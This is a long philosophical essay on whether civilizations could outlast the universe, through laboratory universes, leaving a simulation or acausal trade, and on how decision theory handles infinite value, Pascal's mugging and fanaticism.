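Another way to survive the end of the universe is to start a new one. *How to create a universe* describes how, in 1987, Edward Farhi and Alan Guth considered a bubble of "false vacuum" surrounded by ordinary empty space. A false vacuum is space that contains extra energy and can therefore expand explosively. Cosmologists call this kind of expansion inflation, and many think our own universe began with it. The new universe would lie inside the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, and would eventually detach from its parent. It could grow enormous without pushing anything aside in the laboratory, because it would create its own space.

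The ingredients for a child universe are not obviously out of reach. *Child Universes in the Laboratory* (Ansoldi and Guendelman, 2006) gives a starting mass of about 10 kilograms, on one common assumption about the energies involved, but the required density is far beyond any present technology.

The obstacle Farhi and Guth found is that any bubble large enough to inflate must start from a singularity, a point at which the known laws of physics break down. They derived this from a theorem by Roger Penrose. *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?* summarizes the result by stating that a bubble without a singularity in its past is too small and collapses. Collapsing matter may end in a singularity, but the bubble would need one at the start, and nobody knows how to supply it.

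The theorem applies only to classical physics. In quantum mechanics, an object can sometimes "tunnel" through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Around 1990, Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven, and separately Fischler, Morgan and Polchinski, calculated the chance that a small bubble without a singularity would tunnel into a large one that inflates. The main difficulty is that a small bubble collapses as soon as it forms, which leaves it almost no time to tunnel.

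*Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles* adds two reasons for doubt. The calculations assume a perfectly spherical bubble, but small irregularities grow as the bubble expands. If it starts small enough, they will badly distort it before it might tunnel. The physicist Tom Banks also pointed out that the inflating region seems to have many more possible internal states than the black hole that is supposed to contain it. The tunneling calculation is also questionable because it should describe a continuous geometry linking the small bubble to the large one, but Farhi and his co-authors could construct only what they called a pseudo-manifold, in which some points count more than once.

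Other researchers have tried to avoid these problems with unusual forms of matter. Fields on the bubble's surface might hold it steady long enough to tunnel. Another proposal merges two magnetic monopoles, which are hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole. Each has too little magnetic charge to inflate, but the merged monopole has enough. Physicists have not found a magnetic monopole. *The universe out of a breathing bubble* (2008) discusses matter that violates the usual conditions on energy, which would let a bubble avoid the obstacle without tunnelling. Ansoldi and Guendelman concluded that most of the problems in the earliest proposals were still unsolved.

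Even a successful experiment might not help its makers. In the standard models, the new universe is cut off from the old one, so nobody could move in or bring anything back. Ansoldi and Guendelman left open whether the separation is complete. In one model, the new universe changes the faint radiation that the black hole gives off, so its makers could at least learn that it exists. Ansoldi and Guendelman also mention a suggestion by Anthony Zee and colleagues that a creator could leave a message for the universe's future inhabitants. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* considers sending messages, or even representatives, to later civilizations, which could do the same for those after them. Something of a civilization might then outlast it.

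More resources would allow more attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance of one in a million, a million attempts give a 63 percent chance that at least one works, and five million give more than 99 percent. If the process is physically impossible, no number of attempts will help. The apparatus could also require a lot of resources. Turchin cites the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's claim that testing quantum gravity would take an accelerator the size of the Milky Way. But about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even a project of that size would not need everyone's share.

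### Travelling back in time

XiXiDu's first suggestion, time travel, has the least support. Einstein's equations have solutions in which a traveller could return to her own past. Kurt Gödel published one in 1949, but it describes a rotating universe unlike ours. Later designs based on wormholes need matter with negative energy, and Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics prevent such machines from working. Turchin includes manipulating time among his seven approaches to surviving the end of the universe, but he also speculates that time travel could violate causality and make the universe stop existing.

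A working time machine might still not provide more resources. If there is only one consistent history, a traveller from the far future arrives among stars whose output is already part of that history, so she can't burn the same hydrogen twice. At best she could use starlight that seemed to have gone to waste, which would be another way to use one universe well. Time travel would support many more beings only if each journey opened a new branch of history with its own stars. It would then amount to travel to another universe, and nobody knows whether devoting more resources to it would make it more likely to work.

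### Leaving a simulation

If our world is a computer program, the resources of all its stars may be trivial compared with those of the world that runs it. Wei Dai explored this possibility in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), drawing on the physicist Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, which holds that every mathematical structure exists just as our universe does. In that case, many other universes probably contain simulations of ours, and some of them have vastly more computing power than we do. Dai was interested in hosts much richer than those in Bostrom's simulation argument, which is about descendants in a universe much like this one who simulate their ancestors.

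He listed four ways out of a simulation. A superintelligence might find a flaw in the software or hardware, or exploit a flaw in the psychology of whoever runs the simulation. The simulators might also let people out because they thought it right, or because they wanted someone to talk to or play with. Finding a flaw in the software or hardware could work even if nobody built the simulation on purpose, since a very large universe may happen to contain a process that computes ours.

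None of this helps unless minds can run on a different computer and the hosts let newcomers use their resources. If Tegmark is right, exact copies of us probably live in many simulations, some of which have no exit, and perhaps in an unsimulated universe too. No copy can tell which one it is, so they will all make the same decision. If they spend 1 percent of their resources on escape and only a tenth of them can get out, the other nine-tenths waste that 1 percent.

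Dai imagined that a superintelligence would use some of this universe's resources to search for richer universes that it could enter or influence, so a larger share would allow a wider search. But an appeal to the simulators' goodwill might take almost no resources. A very large search could be dangerous if the computing uses up the simulators' own resources, because they could switch the program off.

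Turchin describes a stranger way to leave the universe, from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. People build a computer that runs their minds, then turn it off. If every mathematical structure exists, the computer's later states still exist, and the people in them live on. But those states would exist whether or not anybody built the computer, so this route gives no reason to use any resources.

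### Influence without travel

Dai pointed out that people might affect a larger universe without entering it. One of his examples involves a halting oracle, a device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. No ordinary computer can do this for every program, but on Tegmark's hypothesis some universes contain such devices. Suppose someone in one of those universes asks the oracle about a program that computes our history and stops only if we cure a certain disease. The oracle's answer, and so what the person does next, then depends on our choice. A superintelligence elsewhere might also work out what we will decide by reasoning about us, without simulating us step by step.

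These possibilities led Dai to a conclusion quite unlike XiXiDu's. He worried about mistakes, and did not think people should start gathering resources for an escape. A civilization might never notice that it can affect larger universes, might miscalculate what doing so is worth, or might not know how to value the unfamiliar beings it finds there. No experiment would reveal such errors, so *Beyond Astronomical Waste* recommends improving humanity's philosophical competence before anyone has to make the decision.

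Getting philosophical judgements right could matter more than having more resources. Suppose, using invented numbers, that success depends on five independent judgements, each with an 80 percent chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is about 33 percent. Improving each to 90 percent raises that to about 59 percent, while doubling the resources spent on a mistaken plan achieves nothing.

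Dai saw advanced AI as the best opportunity to make this improvement. He wanted AI systems that help people correct their philosophical errors, rather than systems that are brilliant at everything else but defer to their users on philosophy. One critic in the comments agreed that humanity needs to mature philosophically, but expected that people could deliberate first and build a more competent AI later. Dai doubted that most people would choose to deliberate first, and thought that with an AI's help they might argue themselves into values they could never recover from.

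He was unsure whether the idea was a form of Pascal's mugging, but he emphasized that he was only asking people to get into a position to find out whether paying the mugger is right, not to pay. Turchin compares using all available time and matter for survival to Pascal's wager. He also thinks that a civilization would need a perfect understanding of high-energy physics before it could decide how to fight the end of the universe. Both positions give people a reason to postpone the sacrifice, but not to rule it out.

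### Do larger universes deserve most of our concern?

Dai thought anyone who wants to prevent astronomical waste probably shouldn't limit themselves to this universe. Commenters on his post argued at length about how much more larger universes matter.

One reader suggested that we might weight universes by how simple they are to describe. Our universe has fairly simple laws, so it might already hold much of the total weight, which would limit what even a perfect total utilitarian could gain from the others. Dai replied that the gain could still be several orders of magnitude. Under some ways of distributing moral weight over the regions of space and time within a universe, most of our universe would contain nothing of value, because it can support so little computation for its size.

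The critic who disagreed about AI and philosophy also thought that a ratio of a hundred to one came from a mistake in averaging. Suppose someone has 10 percent confidence in a view on which a large universe and ours are equally valuable, and 90 percent in a view on which ours is negligible by comparison. If the large universe is worth 1 on both views, ours is worth at least 0.1 on average, so the large one is worth at most ten times as much. If ours is worth 1 on both views instead, the ratio can be arbitrarily high. The comparison of linear and bounded utility had the same problem, and neither side had a method that settled it.

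Dai gave an example in which our own universe turns out to support either 10^120 operations or 10^(10^120). He guessed that over 80 percent of the part of him that cares about astronomical waste would consider the larger number at least a hundred times as good. The critic put the figure at 50 or 60 percent for himself, a surprisingly small disagreement about values.

They disagreed more about what to do. The critic thought that larger universes are much harder to influence than ours, except by trade, so their being moderately more valuable would not change anyone's priorities. Even someone who cares mainly about infinite universes should probably secure this one first, then use its resources to trade or to look for other ways to reach them. This argument supports the commenter who answered XiXiDu, at least on donations today.

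### A deal that nobody made

Physicists once thought our universe might support unlimited computation, but their best guess now is a limit of about 10^120 operations. In 2014, Dai had also argued for something close to the opposite of XiXiDu's worry, asking whether a utilitarian who learns of this limit should care less about what happens here.

He imagined two people at a time when a small universe and a vast one seemed equally likely. Tom is a total utilitarian and Eve is an egoist. They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it is vast, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom expects to lose money, but he cares most about having influence where the most is at stake. If the value of a dollar to him is proportional to the size of the universe, the deal benefits him whenever the vast universe is more than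 ten times as large as the small one.

Most people are partly Tom and partly Eve. Bostrom and Ord propose handling moral uncertainty by imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems. The utilitarian delegates would have made Tom's deal with the others, giving up their votes in a small universe in return for more votes in a vast one. Now that the universe looks small, a person with mixed views should act as if the utilitarians had lost those votes, and care much less about astronomical waste. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* recalls this argument as a reason for utilitarians to act as if they had traded influence here for influence in richer universes.

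The obvious objection is that nobody made the deal. Dai was relying on updateless decision theory, in which people follow the policy that would have looked best before they learned where they are. He admitted that the conclusion was counterintuitive, that the theory might be wrong, and that nobody knew how to apply it to human beings. He still cared about astronomical waste himself. One reader doubted that people could keep their side of such a bargain in a vast universe, because extreme sacrifices would wear them out. The reader also thought that ordinary reasoning already captures what is sensible in the argument, since someone who learns that the future is smaller than she hoped will give less to causes that depend on its size.

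If the argument works, it weakens the cosmic case for donating, but not the case for donating to protect people alive today. How it affects the later sacrifice depends on how we describe the deal. Tom gave up his influence on the assumption that only 10^120 operations were available to anyone. If a friendly AI found a way into a richer universe, that assumption would be false, and the utilitarian delegates could claim their votes back.

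### Trading with universes out of reach

Acausal trade extends the kind of deal made by Tom and Eve, who could have met, to agents who can never communicate but can predict each other. A superintelligence in our universe might simulate other possible universes to work out what the agents there want. It would then produce some of what they want, expecting that they have predicted this and are doing the same for it.

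Such agents can benefit from division of labour. *Universes can specialize*, a post from April 2026, gives an example in which we want as many "widgets" as possible, while agents in another universe want "diamonds". Different laws of physics may make each easier to produce in one universe than in the other. In the example, our universe could make 100 widgets or 1,000 diamonds, and theirs could make 1,000 widgets or 100 diamonds. If each universe makes what its own inhabitants want, the total is 100 widgets and 100 diamonds, but if each makes what it produces best, the total is 1,000 of each. The post concludes that, if people mostly get acausal trade right, they will fill most of our universe with whatever it is best at producing, even if nobody here wants it for its own sake.

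The author doubts that this trade would closely resemble a market. The traders might instead agree on a compromise between all their goals and pursue it together. Emery Cooper, a researcher who commented on a draft, also expected compromise goods to be important, because many sets of values concern groups of complex minds, and one group may partly satisfy several of them. Another commenter, Anthony DiGiovanni, thought that people working on the subject already accept specialization as a starting point.

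Goods made in another universe can't be sent to this one, so one reader asked how he would benefit from them. The answer was that he benefits only if he cares what exists there, as many people care about the welfare of strangers they will never meet. Other readers asked why anyone should believe in these universes. The author declined to argue for that, or for the feasibility of acausal trade, but mentioned several well-known AI researchers who take it seriously. Somebody objected, reasonably, that citing respected people is no substitute for the argument.

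The most technical objection was that trade requires each side to respond to the other. We can't affect what happens in an unreachable universe, so if we make fewer widgets, nobody there will make more of them for us. The author replies with Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box and leave a second, smaller prize behind. The box's contents are fixed before you choose, yet people who leave the smaller prize end up rich. Similarly, if other agents predict our decisions using the same reasoning we use to make them, our choosing to cooperate goes together with their cooperation. People who think that only physical effects should count in a decision will reject this reply. The trade would also be pointless if advanced minds everywhere end up wanting the same things.

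If acausal trade works, it changes the earlier calculation about giving up a share of the universe. A laboratory needs only a certain amount of equipment, but a trader with twice the resources can offer about twice as much, so each person's share would buy something in proportion to its size. The critic of Dai's 2018 post also concluded that in a frictionless market, the price our resources fetch matters, rather than how much we value this universe for its own sake, just as a worker decides how many hours to work based on the wage and not on whether he likes the product.

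### Does the boundary matter?

Most of the galaxies that astronomers can observe are already beyond our reach, so for practical purposes they might as well be in a universe that has detached from ours. But if Dyson's scheme worked, a single universe could hold an unlimited amount of thought, more than a million universes that run down could hold.

A total utilitarian therefore has no reason to count universes. One universe with a million times the resources of ours is as good as a million copies of ours, if people can use it equally well. She needs to know how many resources humanity might reach, how likely it is to affect them, and what share of them it could affect. Suppose a route has a 1 percent chance of giving people control over a thousandth of the resources in a million universes like ours. On average, that is worth ten of our universes. Certain control over half of a single universe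 with thirty times our resources is worth fifteen, so it would be the better choice.

The same comparison applies to copies of ourselves. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* opens with a remark by a LessWrong user called steven0461, who asked whether it is more valuable to control structures that probably exist many times or to have a tiny chance of controlling everything. If a million copies of a person make the same decision, and we count all its effects, a small improvement at home becomes a million without any of the copies having to travel.

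The boundary can still matter to people who want something other than the largest total, such as those who want humanity to last forever. Someone who wants to stay alive has a reason to leave a simulation if her mind can survive the move, but that wish gives her no reason to create a universe she can never enter, however many happy people will live there.

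## Infinite value and tiny probabilities

In *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, XiXiDu claimed that anything which could avert the end of the universe has "effectively infinite expected utility". He might have meant that the value is literally infinite, because people who escaped could live well forever, or that it is finite but so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Both readings cause problems for expected utility, for different reasons.

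### If the value is literally infinite

The best-known argument of this kind is Pascal's Wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should commit themselves to God because they will gain an eternity of happiness if God exists. If the chance that God exists is p, the expected utility of commitment is p × ∞ plus something finite. This is infinite however small p is, while the expected utility of refusing is only finite.

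The philosophers Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* why the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose you toss a coin and commit yourself only if it lands heads. Your expected utility is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is still infinite. The same is true if you commit yourself only when one particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. Hájek argues that it may be true of anything you do, since any act might leave some chance that you will commit yourself later.

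Someone who owns a share of the universe after a friendly AI exists is in a similar position. If her share could help bring about an endless future, giving it away has infinite expected utility. But so do tossing a coin to decide and going to bed, because she might wake up feeling generous or the AI might escape without her help. Since all her options have infinite expected utility, the rule of maximizing expected utility gives her no reason to prefer giving her share away.

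She could even deliberate forever, because her expected utility is already infinite as long as she thinks she might decide to give. Some philosophers answer that people can't rationally assign probabilities to their own choices while making them. Hájek and Jackson reply that the value of deliberating would then be undefined, and infinity isn't greater than an undefined quantity.

The problem is worse if harms can also be infinite. If an act has some chance of leading to an endless paradise and some chance of leading to an endless hell, its expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. A commenter on XiXiDu's post noted that an agent can avoid such sums by using only three utilities, but it then has very few preferences. For example, if the three utilities are for infinitely good outcomes, infinitely bad outcomes and everything else, the agent values a cured disease and a stubbed toe equally.

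Bostrom discussed a related problem, which he called "infinitarian paralysis", in his essay *Infinite Ethics*. Some mainstream cosmological theories suggest that space is infinite and contains infinitely many inhabited planets. If so, total happiness would already be infinite, and in ordinary arithmetic nothing people do could increase it.

### Putting infinite prospects in order

Most people would prefer a 90 percent chance of an endless good life to a 10 percent chance of one. This suggests a simple fix, which is to choose the option that makes the infinite outcome most likely.

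*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) proposes an arithmetic that gives this result. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. One unit of happiness every year forever adds up to an infinite number called ω, and two units every year add up to 2ω. If the first year is worth 0 instead of 1, the total falls from ω to ω − 1, so a finite difference still changes the total. A 10 percent chance of ω is worth a tenth of ω.

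In this arithmetic, raising q, the chance of escape, by Δq adds about Δq × ω to the expected value, which is infinite if Δq is any ordinary positive number. In the earlier example, a share of one ten-billionth of the universe raised q by 10^-11. Even that increase would now be worth more than any finite sacrifice.

But the top-ranked option is whatever most raises the chance of an endless future, which might not be a gift to the AI. A person might do more good by using her share to keep civilization stable or to check the AI's plan for mistakes. For a donor today, existential-risk work and savings for the AI are both meant to bring about the same infinite outcome, so the choice between them still depends on the earlier comparison of Δp/p with Δq/q, where risk work comes out ahead on most of the figures given.

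The repair has serious drawbacks. It ranks an option that improves the chance of an endless future by one part in 10^100 above a certain cure for every disease on Earth. It also breaks a rule of standard decision theory called continuity. If someone prefers an endless future to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing, continuity requires some gamble between the endless future and nothing that is exactly as good as the dollar. With infinite value there is no such gamble, because any chance of the endless future above zero is better than the dollar and a zero chance is worse. Ord thinks it is reasonable either to give up continuity here or to restate it to allow infinitely small probabilities.

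Infinitely small probabilities could also cancel the infinite reward. If a gift has a 1/ω chance of bringing about an endless future worth ω, its expected value is 1/ω × ω, or 1. But it is hard to see why anybody should have exactly that degree of confidence. A more natural response is to treat the probability as vague. Hájek has argued that Pascal's Wager fails for someone whose estimate is a range that includes zero, and many people may have such a range for the chance of leaving the universe. Critics answer that anything possible deserves a probability above zero, so the range should exclude zero.

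Ord acknowledges problems that his method doesn't yet solve. To add up happiness across infinite space, it needs a central point to start from, and physicists don't think our universe has one. The result can also depend on the order of addition. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses contributes 1 to the expected value, so adding toss by toss gives ω. Adding by the size of the prize, as Ord prefers, gives roughly the base-2 logarithm of ω, which is also infinite but much smaller.

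### Pascal's mugging

An argument like Pascal's can work without an infinite reward. Hájek and Jackson observe that the Wager has only finitely many readers, so one of them must assign the lowest positive probability to God's existence. A large enough finite reward would persuade even that reader. Similarly, suppose giving a share means losing 1 unit of utility, and nobody thinks the chance that it leads to escape is below 10^-30. A reward of 10^31 is then enough to make everyone give, just as an infinite reward would be.

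Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky invented in 2007, involves such a reward. In Bostrom's version, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days by magic in return. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in 10 quadrillion. Multiplying the two gives 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over his wallet. If Pascal had been ten thousand times more sceptical, the mugger could have promised ten thousand times as many days.

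A commenter on XiXiDu's post argues that larger promises aren't always proportionally less probable under Solomonoff induction, a formal rule for assigning probabilities that LessWrong writers often treat as an ideal. The rule favors simpler hypotheses, halving a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. Suppose that describing a mugger who can help 10^(10^100) people takes 100 more binary digits than describing one who can help a single person. The first mugger is then about 10^30 times less likely, but he promises to help 10^(10^100) times as many people.

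The problem also arises without a mugger. A stranger in a stadium might have magic powers and a wish to reward generosity, so Pascal could offer her his wallet. Hiller and Hansen have suggested that these possibilities cancel out, because for every stranger who would reward the gift, another would reward Pascal for keeping his money. This would work if the two were exactly equally likely, but with rewards this large, the slightest difference in probability would decide what Pascal should do.

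Giving to a malaria charity might save a child who grows up to help 10^18 people, and the mugger offers no good reason to think that paying him is likelier to help that many. A donor to existential-risk work can offer a reason, because working directly on preventing extinction does seem likelier to prevent it than saving a random child. Yudkowsky has said that he regrets inventing the term "Pascal's mugging", because people now apply it to any charity with high stakes, whether or not its chance of success is low.

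### The Lifespan Dilemma

XiXiDu also listed Yudkowsky's Lifespan Dilemma as a case where current ideas about rationality seem to fail. In the dilemma, a series of small steps that each look sensible leads to a tiny chance of a vast reward.

Suppose a woman has an 80 percent chance of living for a billion years and will otherwise die today. Somebody offers to make the long life ten times longer if she lets them cut her chance of getting it by 1 percent, from 80 percent to 79.2 percent. She agrees, and then gets the same offer again. These invented numbers show how the trades add up.

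| Trades accepted | Chance of the long life | Length of the long life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10^9 years |
| 1 | 79.2% | 10^10 years |
| 10 | 72% | 10^19 years |
| 100 | 29% | 10^109 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 29,000 | 10^1009 years |

Each trade multiplies the average number of years by 9.9. If she values every year equally, she should accept them all, although after a thousand trades she will almost certainly die today.

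The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that such sequences leave only three options, all unpleasant. The woman can be reckless and keep trading. She can be timid and refuse at some point, however much longer the next life would be. Or she can judge each trade an improvement but the last position worse than the first. Her preferences would then be intransitive, meaning that she could prefer C to B and B to A without preferring C to A.

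Timidity seems less reasonable when it is applied to a particular choice. Suppose the utility of living L years is L / (L + 1 billion), which has a ceiling of 1. The woman then accepts two trades, which give her a 78.4 percent chance of living 100 billion years. She refuses the next trade even if it offers an endless life, because her chance of getting it would be only 77.6 percent. According to Hájek and Jackson, Beckstead and Thomas consider this much risk aversion implausible. But a person who can't imagine what she would do with the extra years might disagree.

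People who reject timidity and intransitivity are left with fanaticism. This is the view that any guaranteed finite good is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough finite good, however tiny the chance. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance of saving a billion lives might be better than saving 1,000 lives for sure, since it saves 100,000 on average. Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism by arguing that its alternatives have worse consequences. One is that, as with a ceiling on total value, opponents' choices today may depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Jeffrey Russell thinks the situation is "unstable", because some plausible principles support fanaticism and others count against it.

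Christian Tarsney has looked for a middle course by considering how little we know about the rest of the universe. Suppose we can choose between a certain benefit of 1 and a 10 percent chance of a benefit of 20, and we want the total value in the universe, including a large and unknown amount of good and bad elsewhere, to reach a particular level. The certain benefit makes the difference only if the total would otherwise fall exactly 1 short. The gamble has a 10 percent chance of making the difference if the total would otherwise fall anywhere from 1 to 20 short. If those 20 shortfalls are about equally likely, the gamble is about twice as likely to make the difference. With enough uncertainty, including a sufficient chance of extremely good or bad totals, the gamble is more likely to make the difference whatever the level, so it is better in a sense that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude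 to risk.

The argument stops working when the chance of winning gets too small. If the unknown total is spread evenly over 10^15 possible values, the certain benefit has a one-in-10^15 chance of making the difference. A gamble with a one-in-10^20 chance of winning can't match that, however large its prize, and Tarsney's approach lets people choose either option. He therefore allows people to refuse extreme muggings but asks them to accept many ordinary long shots. The drawback is that the right choice again depends on distant places that nobody here can affect.

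### Unlimited utility and infinite lotteries

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has shown that unlimited utility can lead to a contradiction. For example, a lottery might offer a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 1, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 9, and so on, with each prize worth three times the last.

We can now replace every prize with a coin toss between the next prize and nothing. An even chance of 3 is better than a certain 1, an even chance of 9 is better than a certain 3, and so on. Since every part of the lottery has improved, the new lottery should be better. But it offers a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 9, and so on. This is the original lottery without its prize of 1, so it should be worse.

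Four conditions clash here:

- No lottery is both better and worse than another.
- For every prize, there is another that is more than twice as good.
- If every part of a lottery gets better, the lottery gets better, even if it has infinitely many parts.
- People have preferences about lotteries with infinitely many prizes.

Anyone who accepts a ceiling on utility rejects the second condition. One critic instead questioned the fourth, because any real casino would run out of money before paying the larger prizes. Christiano replied that our beliefs about the universe may already have the form of such a lottery, because much larger universes may be less likely than ours, but the number of people in them can grow faster than their probability falls. He thought it would be odd to defend unlimited utility by excluding beliefs that people actually have.

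The hyperreal numbers resolve the contradiction by giving up the third condition. On Ord's method, the infinite values of the two lotteries differ only by the missing prize, so the new lottery is worse by exactly half a unit. It is strange that infinitely many improvements produce a worse lottery, but the method at least gives a definite answer. Ord concludes that the mathematical problems of infinity are not enough reason to put a ceiling on utility. A person may still want a ceiling for other reasons, and Ord's method does not make fanaticism more attractive.

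### The laboratory-universe argument

If people should base their choices on tiny chances of vast rewards, they may not end up choosing friendly AI. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* begins with an imaginary argument between two people about a project to reduce existential risk. The first calculates that the project costs a billion dollars and lowers the risk by one in 100,000. Since extinction would mean losing 10^25 years of healthy life, each dollar saves an expected 10^11 years.

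The second person thinks that the calculation leaves out too much and that the true probability is far lower. The first replies that plenty of smart people believe the calculation, so it must have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of being right. That would still leave a million years of healthy life per dollar, which no ordinary charity can match. With this reply, the first person can almost never lose the argument, because any doubt about the calculation becomes another number to multiply by.

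The post compares this with a claim by Alan Dawrst, who thought there was a small but non-negligible chance that humanity's descendants would create infinitely many universes in laboratories. Most of the animals in those universes might be small and short-lived, with far more pain than happiness, so creating these universes would be infinitely bad. If the first person's argument is sound, all philanthropy should arguably focus on preventing such universes if Dawrst is right about the suffering, or on creating them if he is wrong.

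The post considers five ways to avoid this conclusion and finds none convincing. One is to refuse to think about infinity because it is beyond human understanding, but a vast finite number of universes would raise the same problem. Another is to hope that the possible good and harm cancel out. There is no obvious reason why they should, and people could investigate the question by studying physics and asking whether life in our own universe is good on balance.

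A third suggestion is to build a friendly AI and let it decide. But an AI that reflected human values might not be utilitarian, and might create universes because some people thought it would be cool. According to the post, a person who expected the new universes to be terrible could then have a reason to increase existential risk.

The fourth suggestion is to count identical copies of a person only once. However, the universes might be very different, and the expected value then depends on how quickly the probability of getting n different universes falls as n grows. The last suggestion is that each additional being helped matters less than the one before. The post accepts that this may be part of what people value, but any particular rate of decline seems arbitrary, and a fast one would defeat the original argument for reducing existential risk.

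XiXiDu's question sharpens the conflict, because creating a new universe is one way an AI might outlast this one. The same style of reasoning could be used to argue both that people should give everything they own to the project and that they should spend it all on stopping it. Suppose the project would create 10^20 universes, each with a 50.5 percent chance of being worth 1 and a 49.5 percent chance of being worth −1, for an expected value of 10^18. If the estimated chance of a good universe falls by one percentage point, the expected value becomes −10^18, and all of philanthropy would have to switch from funding the project to stopping it.

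XiXiDu wrote in the comments that he didn't know where to draw the line, or whether the risks from AI were above or below it. One person told him that reasoning that leads to a crazy conclusion is probably wrong, and that if the conclusion was right, it would seem less crazy as he learned more. Another thought that her concern for all the "weird infinite" possibilities together had an upper limit, and that they deserved perhaps 1 percent of her planning time. She could then take an interest in laboratory universes without basing her life on them.

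### Tomasik's argument from simulation

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different response to Pascal's mugging. If a vast number of people exist, they can't all have sole control over each other's fate, so you are very unlikely to be the one who does. The chance that you control the fate of N people might be about k/N, for some constant k. The expected number of people affected is then about k, however large N is, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

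Yudkowsky objected that this "leverage penalty" could prevent people from ever believing good evidence. Even if the mugger tore open a fiery portal in the sky to prove his powers, under the penalty you still shouldn't believe him if N were large enough. Brian Tomasik defends a similar conclusion in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*. He argues that a world with enough computing power to hold that many people could also run huge numbers of simulations in which somebody pretends to offer such a deal, so most people who see a portal would be seeing a fake one.

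The penalty affects XiXiDu's later sacrifice less than it might seem, because a person who gives up one of ten billion shares doesn't claim to be the only one in control. But the ten billion people together would still have an extraordinary position, because far more beings might live after them.

Tomasik applies the idea to everyone alive today. Future civilizations may run detailed simulations of planets like ours, most of which would end early because long ones would take too much computing power. If so, most copies of you may live in simulations with no far future to influence. Helping someone nearby does good wherever a copy of you does it, while trying to improve the far future can do good only on the real Earth.

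Let E be the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N the average amount that a civilization like ours will later create with its computers. If a fraction F of N occurs on simulated planets like ours, there are F × N / E simulated Earths for every real one. Helping in the short term is then worth E on the real Earth and another F × N in the simulations.

Helping in the far future is worth N × T × D. Here T measures how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than one today, and D is a discount for the difficulty of having a lasting effect. Dividing the second total by the first gives

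far future / short term = T × D / (E/N + F)

Tomasik roughly guesses that T is 10,000, D is one in a thousand and F is one in a million. E/N is perhaps less than 10^-30, so it hardly affects the sum. These guesses make the far future 10 million times as important as the short term. Without any simulations, they would make it about 10^31 times as important.

As N grows, the ratio approaches but can't exceed T × D / F. If escaping to other universes let a civilization create a million times as much experience, and it spent the same fraction on simulating planets like ours, the ratio would stay at about 10 million. On these assumptions, XiXiDu can't make today's case for the far future any stronger by imagining a larger future.

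The argument doesn't require much confidence in simulations. If there is only a 1 percent chance that F is one in a million, and F is otherwise close to zero, the ratio rises to about a billion, which is still far below 10^31. But the argument does depend on the view, discussed earlier, that people making decisions should count what all their copies do. Someone who thinks she could be either real or simulated, and counts only the effects of her own act, gets the same formula for a given F. But if she is unsure about F, she might focus on the possibility that there are no simulations, because her act could affect the most in that case.

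Even with these discounts, Tomasik expects that the far future will probably still be more important than the short term after a more thorough analysis. His calculation may also be too pessimistic for donors who want to prevent extinction. The discount D includes a factor of 100 for the risk that later generations or AI systems will undo what people achieve now. He notes that this risk is smaller for preventing extinction than for trying to change the future's values. Without that factor, his calculation makes the far future a billion times as important as the short term.

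### What a principled discount would need

XiXiDu's own solution was to discount the utility of extraordinary conclusions. When a commenter asked what to do if the best formal method and intuition still disagree, someone suggested lowering the utility of the method's recommendation "according to your intuition". If the recommendation still ranked best, they said, people should follow it and ignore the intuition from then on.

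This raises the question of how reliable the intuition is. One participant compared relying on it to a driver not looking at her map because she feels that she should turn left. Another worried more about theories, because people who hold a theory for a long time start to find its conclusions natural, and their intuition may no longer warn them when the theory goes wrong. He wanted them to keep a record of their earlier views and check it now and then. But if their old and new intuitions disagree, they still need some way to decide between them.

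The commenter's question, "compared to what?", also applies to charities. On GiveWell's blog in August 2010, Karnofsky compared existential-risk work with the "everyday good works" that increase humanity's resources and skills. A richer and better educated world may be better at dealing with any danger, including unforeseen ones. Karnofsky was not convinced that any idea he had heard for reducing existential risk directly would help humanity survive more than everyday good works would. Under this test, a donor has to discount both options by the same method, and can't choose the one with a large estimate just because nobody has estimated the other.

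The simplest discount is to ignore every probability below some threshold. Suppose people ignore any change in probability smaller than one in a billion. In the earlier examples, they would still count the $10,000 gift to existential-risk work, which raised the chance of a friendly AI by one in ten million, but they would ignore one person's share of the universe, which raised the chance of escape by one in a hundred billion. This looks like the result XiXiDu wanted.

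But the result of applying a threshold depends on how people divide up the choice. If all ten billion people gave up their shares, the chance of escape in that example would rise from 10 to 20 percent, which is not negligible. A $10 gift to risk work likewise falls below the threshold, but a thousand such gifts together are well above it. A commenter on XiXiDu's post raised the same problem. A large event can always be split into many tiny ones, so a consistent rule has to specify which ones people should consider together.

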